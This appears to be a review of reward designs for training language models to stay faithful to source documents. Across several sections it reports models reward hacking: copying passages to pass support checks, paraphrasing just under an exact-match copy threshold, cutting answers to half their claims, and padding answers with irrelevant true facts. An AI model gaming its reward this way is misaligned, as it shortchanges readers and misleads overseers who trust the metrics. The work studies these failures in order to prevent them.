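GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so whether training reinforces a sentence depends on the sentences around it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* illustrates this with two answers to the same question. One has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and gets a reward of 1. The other has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, and gets 2/3. The mean is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the first answer has an advantage of +1 and the second −1. Training therefore makes the copied sentence more likely and the two supported sentences in the second answer less likely. Without the unsupported sentence, the second answer would also have scored 1.

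The researchers calculated how often this would happen in answers the four models wrote before training. They left out sentences whose answer scored exactly the group's average, since GRPO wouldn't make those sentences more or less likely.

| Kind of sentence | Share that GRPO would make more likely |
|---|---|
| Copied | 72.0% |
| Self-written, supported and informative | 75.5% |
| Self-written and vacuous | 58.8% |
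| Self-written and unsupported | 20.7% |

GRPO discourages most unsupported sentences, but it hardly distinguishes good writing from copying. Scoring each sentence separately would not fix that by itself, because a copied sentence is usually supported and would still get a good score. When the researchers trained models with a separate reward for each supported sentence, the models copied more than before in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

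### Authored-Sentence Credit

The researchers' own method, *Authored-Sentence Credit* (ASC), changes both the reward and the unit of comparison. A sentence has to pass three tests to earn anything:

- *It isn't copied.* Less than half of its words fall inside exact matches of five or more words with the passages.
- *It isn't vacuous.* The checker rejects it when given only the question.
- *The passages support it.* The checker gives it a probability of support, $p$, above 0.5.

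If a sentence passes all three, its credit is

$$1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The reward is 0 when the checker's probability that a sentence is supported is at the threshold, and 1 when that probability is 1. A sentence with a probability of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.26, and one with 0.9 gets 0.85, so the model gets more reward for writing sentences that are clearly supported.

ASC then compares each sentence's credit with the credits of every sentence in all eight answers to the question. Suppose the checker is certain about every sentence in the two-answer example. The credits are 0, 1 and 1 for the first answer and 1, 1 and 0 for the second. Together, the six credits have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47.

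| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer: copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| First answer: two supported and self-written | +1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer: two supported and self-written | −1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer: unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

Training now favours all four good sentences, whichever answer they are in. This requires only one more check for each sentence the model writes itself.

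The rule about copying is severe because it gives a copied sentence the same score as an invented one, even if the sentence is a legal definition that the model ought to reproduce exactly. A gentler version could leave copied sentences out of the comparison, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged them. The published experiments include only the severe rule and a version with no rule about copying.

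### What ASC achieved

The researchers trained four models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested them on those two sets and three others. The table shows averages over the five sets for ASC and for the simpler method that rewards each supported sentence. The error rate is the share of sentences the model wrote itself that a judge model rated unsupported. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, comes from a different model family.

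| Model | Error rate before | Simple sentence reward | ASC | Supported self-written sentences per answer before | Simple sentence reward | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 10.7% | 10.9% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 14.7% | 16.1% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

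Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC cut the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported self-written sentences by a median of 46%. It copied less than the original model in all 20, and it refused less often.

ASC stands out more for increasing the number of supported sentences that models write themselves than for improving accuracy. For three of the four models, the simple sentence reward led to a slightly lower average error rate than ASC. But models trained with the simple reward wrote hardly any more supported sentences of their own than before, and copied more.

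Whole answers had a smaller share of unsupported sentences in 18 of the 20 cases, according to a checker that wasn't used in training. This count includes copied sentences, so the share could have risen as self-written sentences, which are unsupported more often, replaced copied ones.

The absolute error rates are less certain than the direction of change. The judge counts a sentence as an error only if it gives "Yes" a probability below 0.00000000035, a threshold the researchers chose because it matched human labels best. For each of 250 "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, human annotators read one self-written sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which was which. They were stricter than the judge, finding 33.2% of the original model's sentences and 24.8% of ASC's unsupported, compared with the judge's 27.9% and 17.4% for the same model and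 question set. The human figures imply that ASC cut errors by about a quarter, while the judge's imply a cut of more than a third.

### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers also removed parts of ASC one at a time in tests with Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copying test, the model copied 33.3% of its words, compared with 22.2% under full ASC and 28.1% before training. Without the test for vacuous sentences, such sentences became more common, and the error rate on ExpertQA, the set of experts' questions, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

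When the three tests were kept but each whole answer got a single advantage, as in GRPO, copying stayed low, at 25.1%, while the error rate rose on four of the five question sets. So the copying test prevents copying, and comparing individual sentences mainly makes the sentences the model writes itself more accurate.

### Are the answers better?

Two judge models compared whole answers and rated ASC's about level with the original model's. ASC's win rate was 51.0% with one judge and 49.1% with the other, counting ties as half a win. The judges preferred the original model to the versions trained with a KL penalty or a copy penalty, and rated the version trained with the simple sentence reward only slightly below ASC.

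Across 75 pairs of answers, two human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 and the original model's in 12, and called the rest ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The annotators preferred ASC over GRPO with a KL penalty somewhat more clearly, by 28 to 14.

ASC has no test of relevance, which may be one reason that more supported sentences don't produce a clear preference. In one published example, the question was about California's tax rate on lottery winnings. According to the passage, the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery but does tax winnings from elsewhere. The original Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered that California doesn't tax lottery winnings at all, and the version with a KL penalty refused to answer. ASC got the tax rules right, then added a sentence about choosing between cash and an annuity paid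 over 30 years. That sentence can earn full credit because it is supported and self-written, but it doesn't help answer the question.

ASC also answers some questions it should refuse. According to the judge, the passages lacked the answer in 85.4% of the cases where the original models refused. ASC answered most of those questions, and the judge usually preferred the refusal, giving ASC a win rate of 32.3% over 181 such comparisons. The researchers suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals.

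### Almost copying

The copying test detects only exact matches, so a close paraphrase counts as self-written. An example about Linux shows how small the difference between copied and self-written text can be. The original Qwen3.5-9B and the ASC version both begin "Linux is an operating system" and end the sentence with "over the last several years", as the source does. In between, the original model has "very much like UNIX" and "increasingly popular", while the ASC version has "very similar to UNIX" and "gained significant popularity".

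Both sentences have 21 words. In the original, 11 of them fall inside matches of at least five words, so the sentence counts as copied. ASC's version counts as self-written because only 10 do, since "popularity" doesn't match the source's "popular". A reader would see no real difference in how much the model had understood.

The Linux sentence isn't typical. The sentences that models wrote themselves after ASC didn't cluster just below the threshold, as they would if ASC had generally taught models to stop just short of it. In 9.2% of them, 40% to 50% of the words were copied, compared with 11.3% for the original models. They also weren't any closer in wording to the passages overall. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the rule. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, and each competing method had only one training run per model.

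### The case for copying

Long and colleagues argue nearly the opposite in a paper on "copy-paste" answers presented at the AI conference ICLR 2026. They say a model should quote the relevant text instead of reinterpreting it, especially in medicine, where a patient may be unable to tell whether a paraphrase is accurate. A quotation also serves as its own evidence because the reader can find it in the source.

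Among the six models whose answers appear in RAGTruth's question-answering data, those that copied more hallucinated less. This pattern also makes copying an effective reward hack. Both sides start from it, so they disagree about whether copying counts as an improvement.

Three procedures aim to produce answers that copy heavily from the context. In the first, a model selects relevant sentences from the context and puts them in order. The second adds short linking sentences between them. In the third, one prompt has a model write an answer, and another has a model review it and ask for more copying while keeping the answer relevant and readable.

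The third procedure worked best overall. With DeepSeek V3 on RAGTruth, it received a MiniCheck faithfulness score of 77.1, compared with 62.3 for a prompt that asked for citations. MiniCheck gives higher scores to copied wording, so some of that difference was to be expected. A judge model that checked for specific kinds of error also rated the third procedure's answers higher on average for three of the four models tested.

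Adding linking sentences often made the answers worse. For three of the four models on RAGTruth, the judge ranked the linked answers last because they drew false connections between unrelated parts of the source. Sentences that are accurate on their own can mislead when a model joins them, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' reordered stories.

Long and colleagues then used DPO with only 365 questions to train small models to prefer these answers to ordinary ones. Their version of Llama 3 8B scored 92.8% on FaithEval's altered facts, well above the scores they measured for Context-DPO and CANOE.

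That comparison favors the method, because most of its training questions came from FaithEval and neither baseline had trained on it. The training responses also had correct or incorrect final answers attached. When Long and colleagues left those out, accuracy on ConFiQA often fell close to the untrained model's. These tests also use short answers, so they don't show that copying makes a paragraph more faithful or useful.

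The paper by Long and colleagues offers evidence on whether CANOE learned to copy its passages, a question the CANOE paper left open. On a measure that gives more weight to longer copied stretches, CANOE scored 2.67, almost the same as an ordinary Llama model told to rely on the context (2.70). Long and colleagues' own model scored 10.49, and CoCoLex, a decoding method that encourages copying, scored 50.08. They call CoCoLex's behaviour "blind copying" because it reproduced long stretches of text but often failed to give the answer. CANOE's low score suggests that it probably didn't hack its reward by copying, at least when answering questions step by step.

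In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that people rated AI search engines as less useful when the engines' citations better supported their statements, with a correlation of −0.96. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness ratings. It often copied or closely paraphrased web pages, including statements irrelevant to the question. The study compared only a handful of engines, so the correlation could easily reflect other differences between them, but irrelevant copying is plausibly part of the explanation.

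For some uses, such as quoting a contract or the dose on a drug label, the reader wants the text copied. *Copying Is Not Grounding* acknowledges this and suggests that ordinary faithfulness rewards already suit such uses. The paper's own results cast doubt on this, because the model that copied most left out many answers it should have included. A developer who wants good quotations would also have to reward relevance and coverage.

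Copying also helps less when no sentence in the source states the answer. Long and colleagues tested their models on questions about medical research papers, including some questions that experts had found hard. Training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9% on questions where the experts had readily agreed on the answer, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% where they had at first disagreed. A Llama 3.1 model got slightly worse on this second group.

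## Why does penalizing unsupported claims make answers shorter, and can rewards prevent it?

A model can avoid unsupported claims by copying or by making fewer claims. In the plain GRPO experiment in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, answers shrank from 74 words to 14. An omitted claim can't be unsupported, and a reward that depends only on support doesn't penalize the omission.

The incentive to say less is strongest when a single unsupported claim removes the whole reward. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, adding a sixth claim to a five-claim answer lowers the chance of earning the reward from 59% to 53%, however useful that claim is to the reader.

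### Half as many claims

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2025 paper from Peking University and the Chinese company Xiaomi, used a reward of this kind. The researchers took 2,000 texts of about 8,000 to 20,000 tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. A language model wrote a question about each text, such as a request for a summary, a comparison or the reasons behind a rule. The training also included short questions and long questions without a document.

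For long answers, the reward was

$$R = S - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{thin}}$$

Here $S$ is 1 if a judge model finds every claim supported and 0 otherwise. The penalty $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The reward already penalized thin answers through $p_{\text{thin}}$, which is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with a few extra details and 1 for one that only answers the question.

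The table shows results on the public questions from FACTS Grounding, for the versions trained without any reward for their reasoning.

| Model | Answers with every claim supported | Share of claims supported | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B before training | 35.0% | 85.2% | 14.2 |
| MiMo-7B after training | 82.3% | 95.4% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 47.1% | 83.6% | 8.5 |
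| Qwen3-4B after training | 82.4% | 92.6% | 4.5 |

Multiplying the last two columns shows that training removed most of the unsupported claims from the answers of MiMo, a Xiaomi model, but also about half of the supported ones. Its average answer went from about 12.1 supported and 2.1 unsupported claims to 5.9 supported and 0.3 unsupported.

GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers in both training and this test, so an error it tends to overlook would count as supported both times. The claim counts also don't show whether the missing claims mattered.

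### How much could shortening alone explain?

The compounding formula $p^n$ gives a rough estimate for MiMo. The table shows the expected share of fully supported answers for each combination of accuracy and length.

| Share of claims supported | 14.2 claims | 6.2 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 85.2% | 10% | 37% |
| 95.4% | 51% | 75% |

The share would have risen from 10% to 37% if MiMo had only written shorter answers, and to 51% if it had only become more accurate. Shortening alone could therefore produce a large improvement, though much less than the whole change. Shortening may also have improved accuracy, because a model that has to drop some claims does best by dropping its lowest-confidence claims.

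The observed figures, 35.0% and 82.3%, are higher than the formula's 10% and 75%, partly because errors cluster and answers differ in length. If half of MiMo's original answers had 4 claims and half had 24, the formula would give about 27%, compared with 11% if all had 14. Any refusals would also raise the observed figures, because the researchers counted a refusal with no claims as fully supported.

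### Paying for detail

The formula also suggests why the deduction for thin answers wasn't enough. At MiMo's original accuracy, a 14-claim answer has an expected reward of about 0.10, even if the judge considers it rich. A 6-claim answer has a higher expected reward even after the full deduction: 0.37 − 0.2, or 0.17.

The researchers tried two other incentives. One gave a reward when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's answer, regardless of accuracy. This reward hardly increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect the judge preferred the short answers because the original ones contained so many hallucinations.

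The other incentive was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original, capped at 1. Answers got longer late in training, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three long-form tests. A likely reason is that an invented claim raises the count as much as a supported one.

A reward for the share of supported claims, instead of the all-or-nothing score, gave slightly better claim-level accuracy and little advantage for whole answers.

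An all-or-nothing reward doesn't always make models say less. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave models a reward of 1 if a judge found no contradiction between an answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. The models answered from memory, and their rate of false claims in long answers fell by 39%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same.

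Several differences could explain this. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a KL penalty, which the Xiaomi group had removed, and stopped training if any general ability fell by more than 10%. Their judge also checked only for contradictions, so claims that the web pages didn't mention weren't penalized. That rule would be too lenient for faithfulness, because the sentence about amoxicillin would pass.

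### A checklist for each question

In August 2026, a group with several of the same members tried a more specific incentive. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no general measure of detail can work, because different questions need different information. The group therefore gave each question its own checklist, which they call a *rubric*.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a checklist, and GPT-OSS-120B merges the two into one with at most 25 points. Some points are required and the rest are optional. For the question about Russian and British Blue cats, a required point might be that British Blues are British Shorthairs with blue coats. An answer that left this out would lose credit, even if it was faithful.

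Let $r$ be the number of required points, $r_c$ the number that the answer covers, and $o$ and $o_c$ the same for optional points. Coverage is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8 \times r_c/r & \text{if a required point is missing} \\ 0.8 + 0.2 \times o_c/o & \text{if all required points are present} \end{cases}$$

With ten required points and four optional ones, an answer that covers eight required points and all four optional ones scores 0.64. An answer that covers all ten required points and two optional ones scores 0.9. If there are no optional points, a complete answer scores 0.8.

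Wang, Yang and colleagues compared five rewards. In the table, $G$ is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradictory sentence and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Support only | $G$ |
| Support, detail and preference | $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1W$ |
| Support and checklist | $0.5G + 0.5C$ |
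| Support, checklist and preference | $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W$ |
| Checklist only | $C$ |

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. In early runs with the Llama model, rewarding only how well claims were supported made answers much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

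### What the checklists changed

On average over four tests, rewarding support alone raised Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers from 0.214 to 0.412 but lowered its coverage from 0.459 to 0.334. Combining the support, checklist and preference rewards raised the share of supported answers less, to 0.273, but also raised coverage, to 0.499. Wang, Yang and colleagues consider this combination the best balance.

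These averages mix faithfulness with factuality, because half of the training prompts had no document and in one of the four tests the model wrote biographies from memory. The biography test accounts for about 70% of the drop in coverage. Qwen's coverage on that test fell from 39% to between 4% and 5% under every reward, including the one for coverage alone, so rewarding support can't be the main cause of the drop there.

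FACTS Grounding, which tests only faithfulness to a document, gives a clearer comparison. The figures below average the scores from two judge models.

| Reward | Qwen: fully supported | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: factual sentences | Llama: fully supported | Llama: coverage | Llama: factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.7% | 60.3% | 9.5 | 36.7% | 62.2% | 18.4 |
| Support only | 81.3% | 42.9% | 4.6 | 76.0% | 42.2% | 7.4 |
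| Support, detail and preference | 70.7% | 55.1% | 8.9 | 64.6% | 32.4% | 7.5 |
| Support and checklist | 61.0% | 72.5% | 13.8 | 78.4% | 73.3% | 16.5 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 58.0% | 75.5% | 15.4 | 76.7% | 69.8% | 13.7 |
| Checklist only | 25.1% | 85.1% | 28.4 | 28.9% | 85.8% | 32.2 |

Adding the checklist to the support reward raised Qwen's coverage by 30 points but lowered its support by 20 points. For Llama there was hardly any trade-off. Its answers covered far more with the checklist than with the support reward alone, and were just as well supported.

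The paper's tables label two Llama models inconsistently. Averaging the detailed results for "support only" gives the figures that the main table lists for "support, detail and preference", and vice versa. One of the tables has evidently swapped the two rows. Llama's result with support and checklist beats both, so the comparison holds whichever table is correct.

### More errors or just more sentences?

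With the checklist-only reward, three quarters of Qwen's answers had at least one unsupported sentence, partly because the answers were long. They averaged 28 factual sentences, compared with fewer than 5 under the support-only reward. Applying the compounding formula in reverse suggests that roughly 95% of the individual sentences were supported, since 0.95^28 is about one quarter.

| Reward for Qwen | Fully supported answers | Estimated support per sentence | Estimated unsupported sentences per answer |
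|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.7% | 91.7% | 0.8 |
| Support only | 81.3% | 95.6% | 0.2 |
| Support and checklist | 61.0% | 96.5% | 0.5 |
| Checklist only | 25.1% | 95.2% | 1.4 |

By this estimate, Qwen's sentences were about as reliable with the checklist reward alone as with the support reward alone. The estimate somewhat overstates the reliability of sentences in long answers, because errors cluster. Still, Wang, Yang and colleagues report that the share of supported claims changed much less between rewards than the other measures did. Most of the difference in how many answers were fully supported seems to come from length.

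Whether the longer answers are better depends on their use. A researcher who will check the source anyway may accept one doubtful sentence in exchange for twice the coverage, while a doctor reading a patient summary may not.

The combined rewards are designed to allow some risk of unsupported claims. Suppose a question has ten required points, and the model could cover one more by adding a sentence with a 90% chance of being supported. Under the reward for support and checklist, the extra point adds 0.5 × 0.08, or 0.04. If the rest of the answer is certain to be supported, the sentence also lowers the expected reward for support by 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so the model does better without it. If the rest has only a 50% chance of being fully supported, that loss falls to 0.025, and the model does better with the sentence. An all-or-nothing support term therefore discourages risk least in the answers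 that are most likely to contain an unsupported claim already.

Rewarding support alone also hurt Qwen on tasks unlike those it was trained on. A judge preferred its creative writing to a fixed baseline 10.8% of the time, down from 20.8%. Rewarding support, checklist and preference together raised this to 29.2%, and rewarding the checklist alone raised it to 37.6%. A story has no source document, so a habit of writing only what a document supports doesn't help with creative writing.

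### What a checklist can miss

A checklist gives an open-ended question something like an answer key, but in *From Refuse to Richness* models wrote the checklists for both training and testing. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B helped make the checklists and were also the two judges for FACTS Grounding. In a pilot on 75 questions, the researchers compared checklists with what other models included in their answers, but this comparison can't reveal a point that all the models overlook.

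The merging rule also favours long answers, because a point becomes required if either writer calls it required. The judge marks each point only as covered or missing, so the coverage score alone doesn't show that the answer got the point right.

A checklist can also leave out things it should test. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a model-written checklist that tests only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer that does this but makes another error still earns the full reward.

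*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the opposite weakness, that an answer can cover every point but include a lot of unnecessary or false material. Its reward is a weighted harmonic mean of coverage and *precision*, which it defines as the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and factually correct. For an answer with full coverage but only 25% precision, the ordinary average is 0.625, while the harmonic mean with equal weights is 0.4. A model therefore gains less by adding filler to reach one more point. Because this precision measures whether content is true, a version for faithfulness would have to measure whether the context supports it instead.

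### Taking the checklist from the source

RioRAG builds its checklists from the documents the model is supposed to use. Wang, Ren and colleagues described the method in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and presented it at ACL, a language-processing conference, in July 2026.

The researchers took 10,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", discarded the human answers, and retrieved web pages for each question. A model extracts short facts from each page separately, then merges them into one list without duplicates. The basic reward is the share of listed facts that the answer contains. If the answer exceeds a set length, the reward falls exponentially with the extra length.

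This design needs no reference answer, and a reader can trace each listed fact to a page. Extracting facts page by page before building the checklist also seems important. When the researchers built it directly from full pages, the trained model included 37.0% of the known facts on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, instead of 72.8%.

RioRAG has no separate penalty for unsupported claims, yet its answers became more faithful. The table shows scores on RAGChecker, a collection of questions with retrieved documents.

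| Method | Known facts included | Faithfulness | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with the retrieved pages | 38.3 | 45.3 | 37.0 |
| DPO | 61.2 | 53.1 | 27.8 |
| RioRAG | 66.3 | 58.2 | 20.9 |

This seems to conflict with the poor support score for checklist only in *From Refuse to Richness*, but RAGChecker scores individual claims, so one error doesn't make a long answer fail. RioRAG's length limit also encourages the model to use its words for facts from the pages. Without the limit, answers grew very long while the reward hardly changed.

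Below the length threshold, though, RioRAG's reward doesn't penalize an invented sentence. In the Super Mario example, the sentence about a carpenter on a train would leave the reward unchanged, just as it did with CANOE. The better faithfulness scores suggest that drawing more facts from the pages still displaces some invented content.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to questions that a model answers from memory. Their checklists contain facts that the model stated before this training and that a Wikipedia search confirmed. These checklists encourage the model to say more of what it knows without pushing it to guess. They add a separate reward for truthfulness because the checklist can't cover every claim in an answer.

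### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, avoid checklists altogether. Their models also answer from memory, and an automatic system checks each claim against Google results. If an answer makes $T$ claims and $F$ of them have support, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. As before, $W$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over the original model's.

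Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the added 1 also discourages very short answers. If all its claims are correct, an answer with one claim scores 1/2 on this term, one with ten scores 10/11, and one with thirty scores 30/31. An answer with no claims scores 0, whereas the Xiaomi group's test counted such an answer as fully supported.

The table shows averages over six tests for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer over the original model's.

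| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Even the precision-only reward raised the number of supported claims, so shortening isn't inevitable. But the answers filled up with true statements that had little to do with the question, and the detail term made this worse. In one early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

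The relevance term largely fixed this. The paper's main model gives the detail term a weight of zero, so its headline gains, 23 points more precision and 23% more supported claims, come from rewarding only precision and relevance. No people checked the answers, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Wang, Yang and colleagues based their reward for support, detail and preference on this design but replaced the precision term with the all-or-nothing score. This removes the partial credit and the small bonus for making more claims, so their results don't show that checklists work better than the original version.

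A model writing from a document can add irrelevant detail even more easily, because a long report contains hundreds of statements that a checker would accept.

### A citation for every claim

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) train a medical model that searches guidelines, drug information and research abstracts. The model then writes an evidence summary and gives a final answer, usually a multiple-choice option. Each claim in the summary must cite a passage the model retrieved.

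The paper describes the sort of error this should prevent. A model recommends the right heart drug, but it cites a trial for a 38% reduction in events, relying on memory, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who relies on the summary will overestimate the drug's benefit.

An entailment model scores each claim against the passages it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness score $f$ is the average. If even one claim scores 0.7 or less, or has no citation, $f$ is −0.5. Leaving out two smaller terms for the quality and number of searches, the reward is

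$$R = a \times [f > 0] + 0.5f$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct final answer and the bracket is 1 if $f$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earns no credit if its evidence fails.

Suppose the final answer is correct and three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The weak third claim makes the reward −0.25. Improving that claim to 0.80 raises the reward to 1.44, while deleting it raises the reward to 1.46. So the threshold prevents good claims from compensating for a bad one, but the model gets a slightly higher reward for deleting the bad claim than for fixing it.

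| Training | Correct final answers | Claims without support from their citations | Match with physicians' evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| Full reward, but correct answers always earn credit | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |

Rewarding only the final answer nearly doubled unsupported claims, just as reasoning steps became less faithful in some of the short-answer experiments. The full reward reversed this increase without lowering accuracy. Physicians who checked 300 claims found a similar gap between the two models.

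The researchers also replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by about 17 points for the model trained with the full reward and by 5 for the answer-only model. The full reward apparently taught the model to use the passages, while the answer-only model relied mostly on memory.

The last column of the table comes closest to measuring coverage. Three physicians listed the claims a good evidence summary should contain for each of 800 questions. F1 again combines precision and recall, measured against those lists. The increase is encouraging, but part of it could come from dropping irrelevant claims. The paper's tests for reward hacking cover vague wording, close copying and manipulated searches, but they don't compare the number of claims.

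MedAgent-R1 may also have an easier task than a report writer. Its evidence has to justify one answer, so rewarding the correct answer also encourages the model to find the right facts. A summary of a 30-page document has no single correct answer to reward.

### What each reward leaves to a judge

The designs replace the vague question of whether an answer is good with narrower ones, and they differ in which parts a judge model still has to decide.

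| Work | What the reward makes checkable | What it leaves to a judge or checker |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* | Whether every claim has support | Each verdict, and whether the answer is too thin |
| *From Refuse to Richness* | Whether the answer covers a written list of points | What belongs on the list, what counts as covered, and support |
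| RioRAG | Whether the answer contains facts from the retrieved pages, and its length | Which facts to extract, and whether the answer contains them |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | How many claims have support from search results | Each verdict, and relevance |
| *MedAgent-R1* | Whether the final answer is right, and whether each claim has a citation | Whether the cited passage supports the claim |

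Of these points, a program alone can check only the length of an answer, the presence of a citation, and the final multiple-choice option. MedAgent-R1 has the most of these checkable points, but its multiple-choice option is still a short answer. Its entailment model had a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 84.2% for unsupported claims in a sample of 200, so the model being trained can sometimes receive the full reward for evidence that doesn't support what it wrote.
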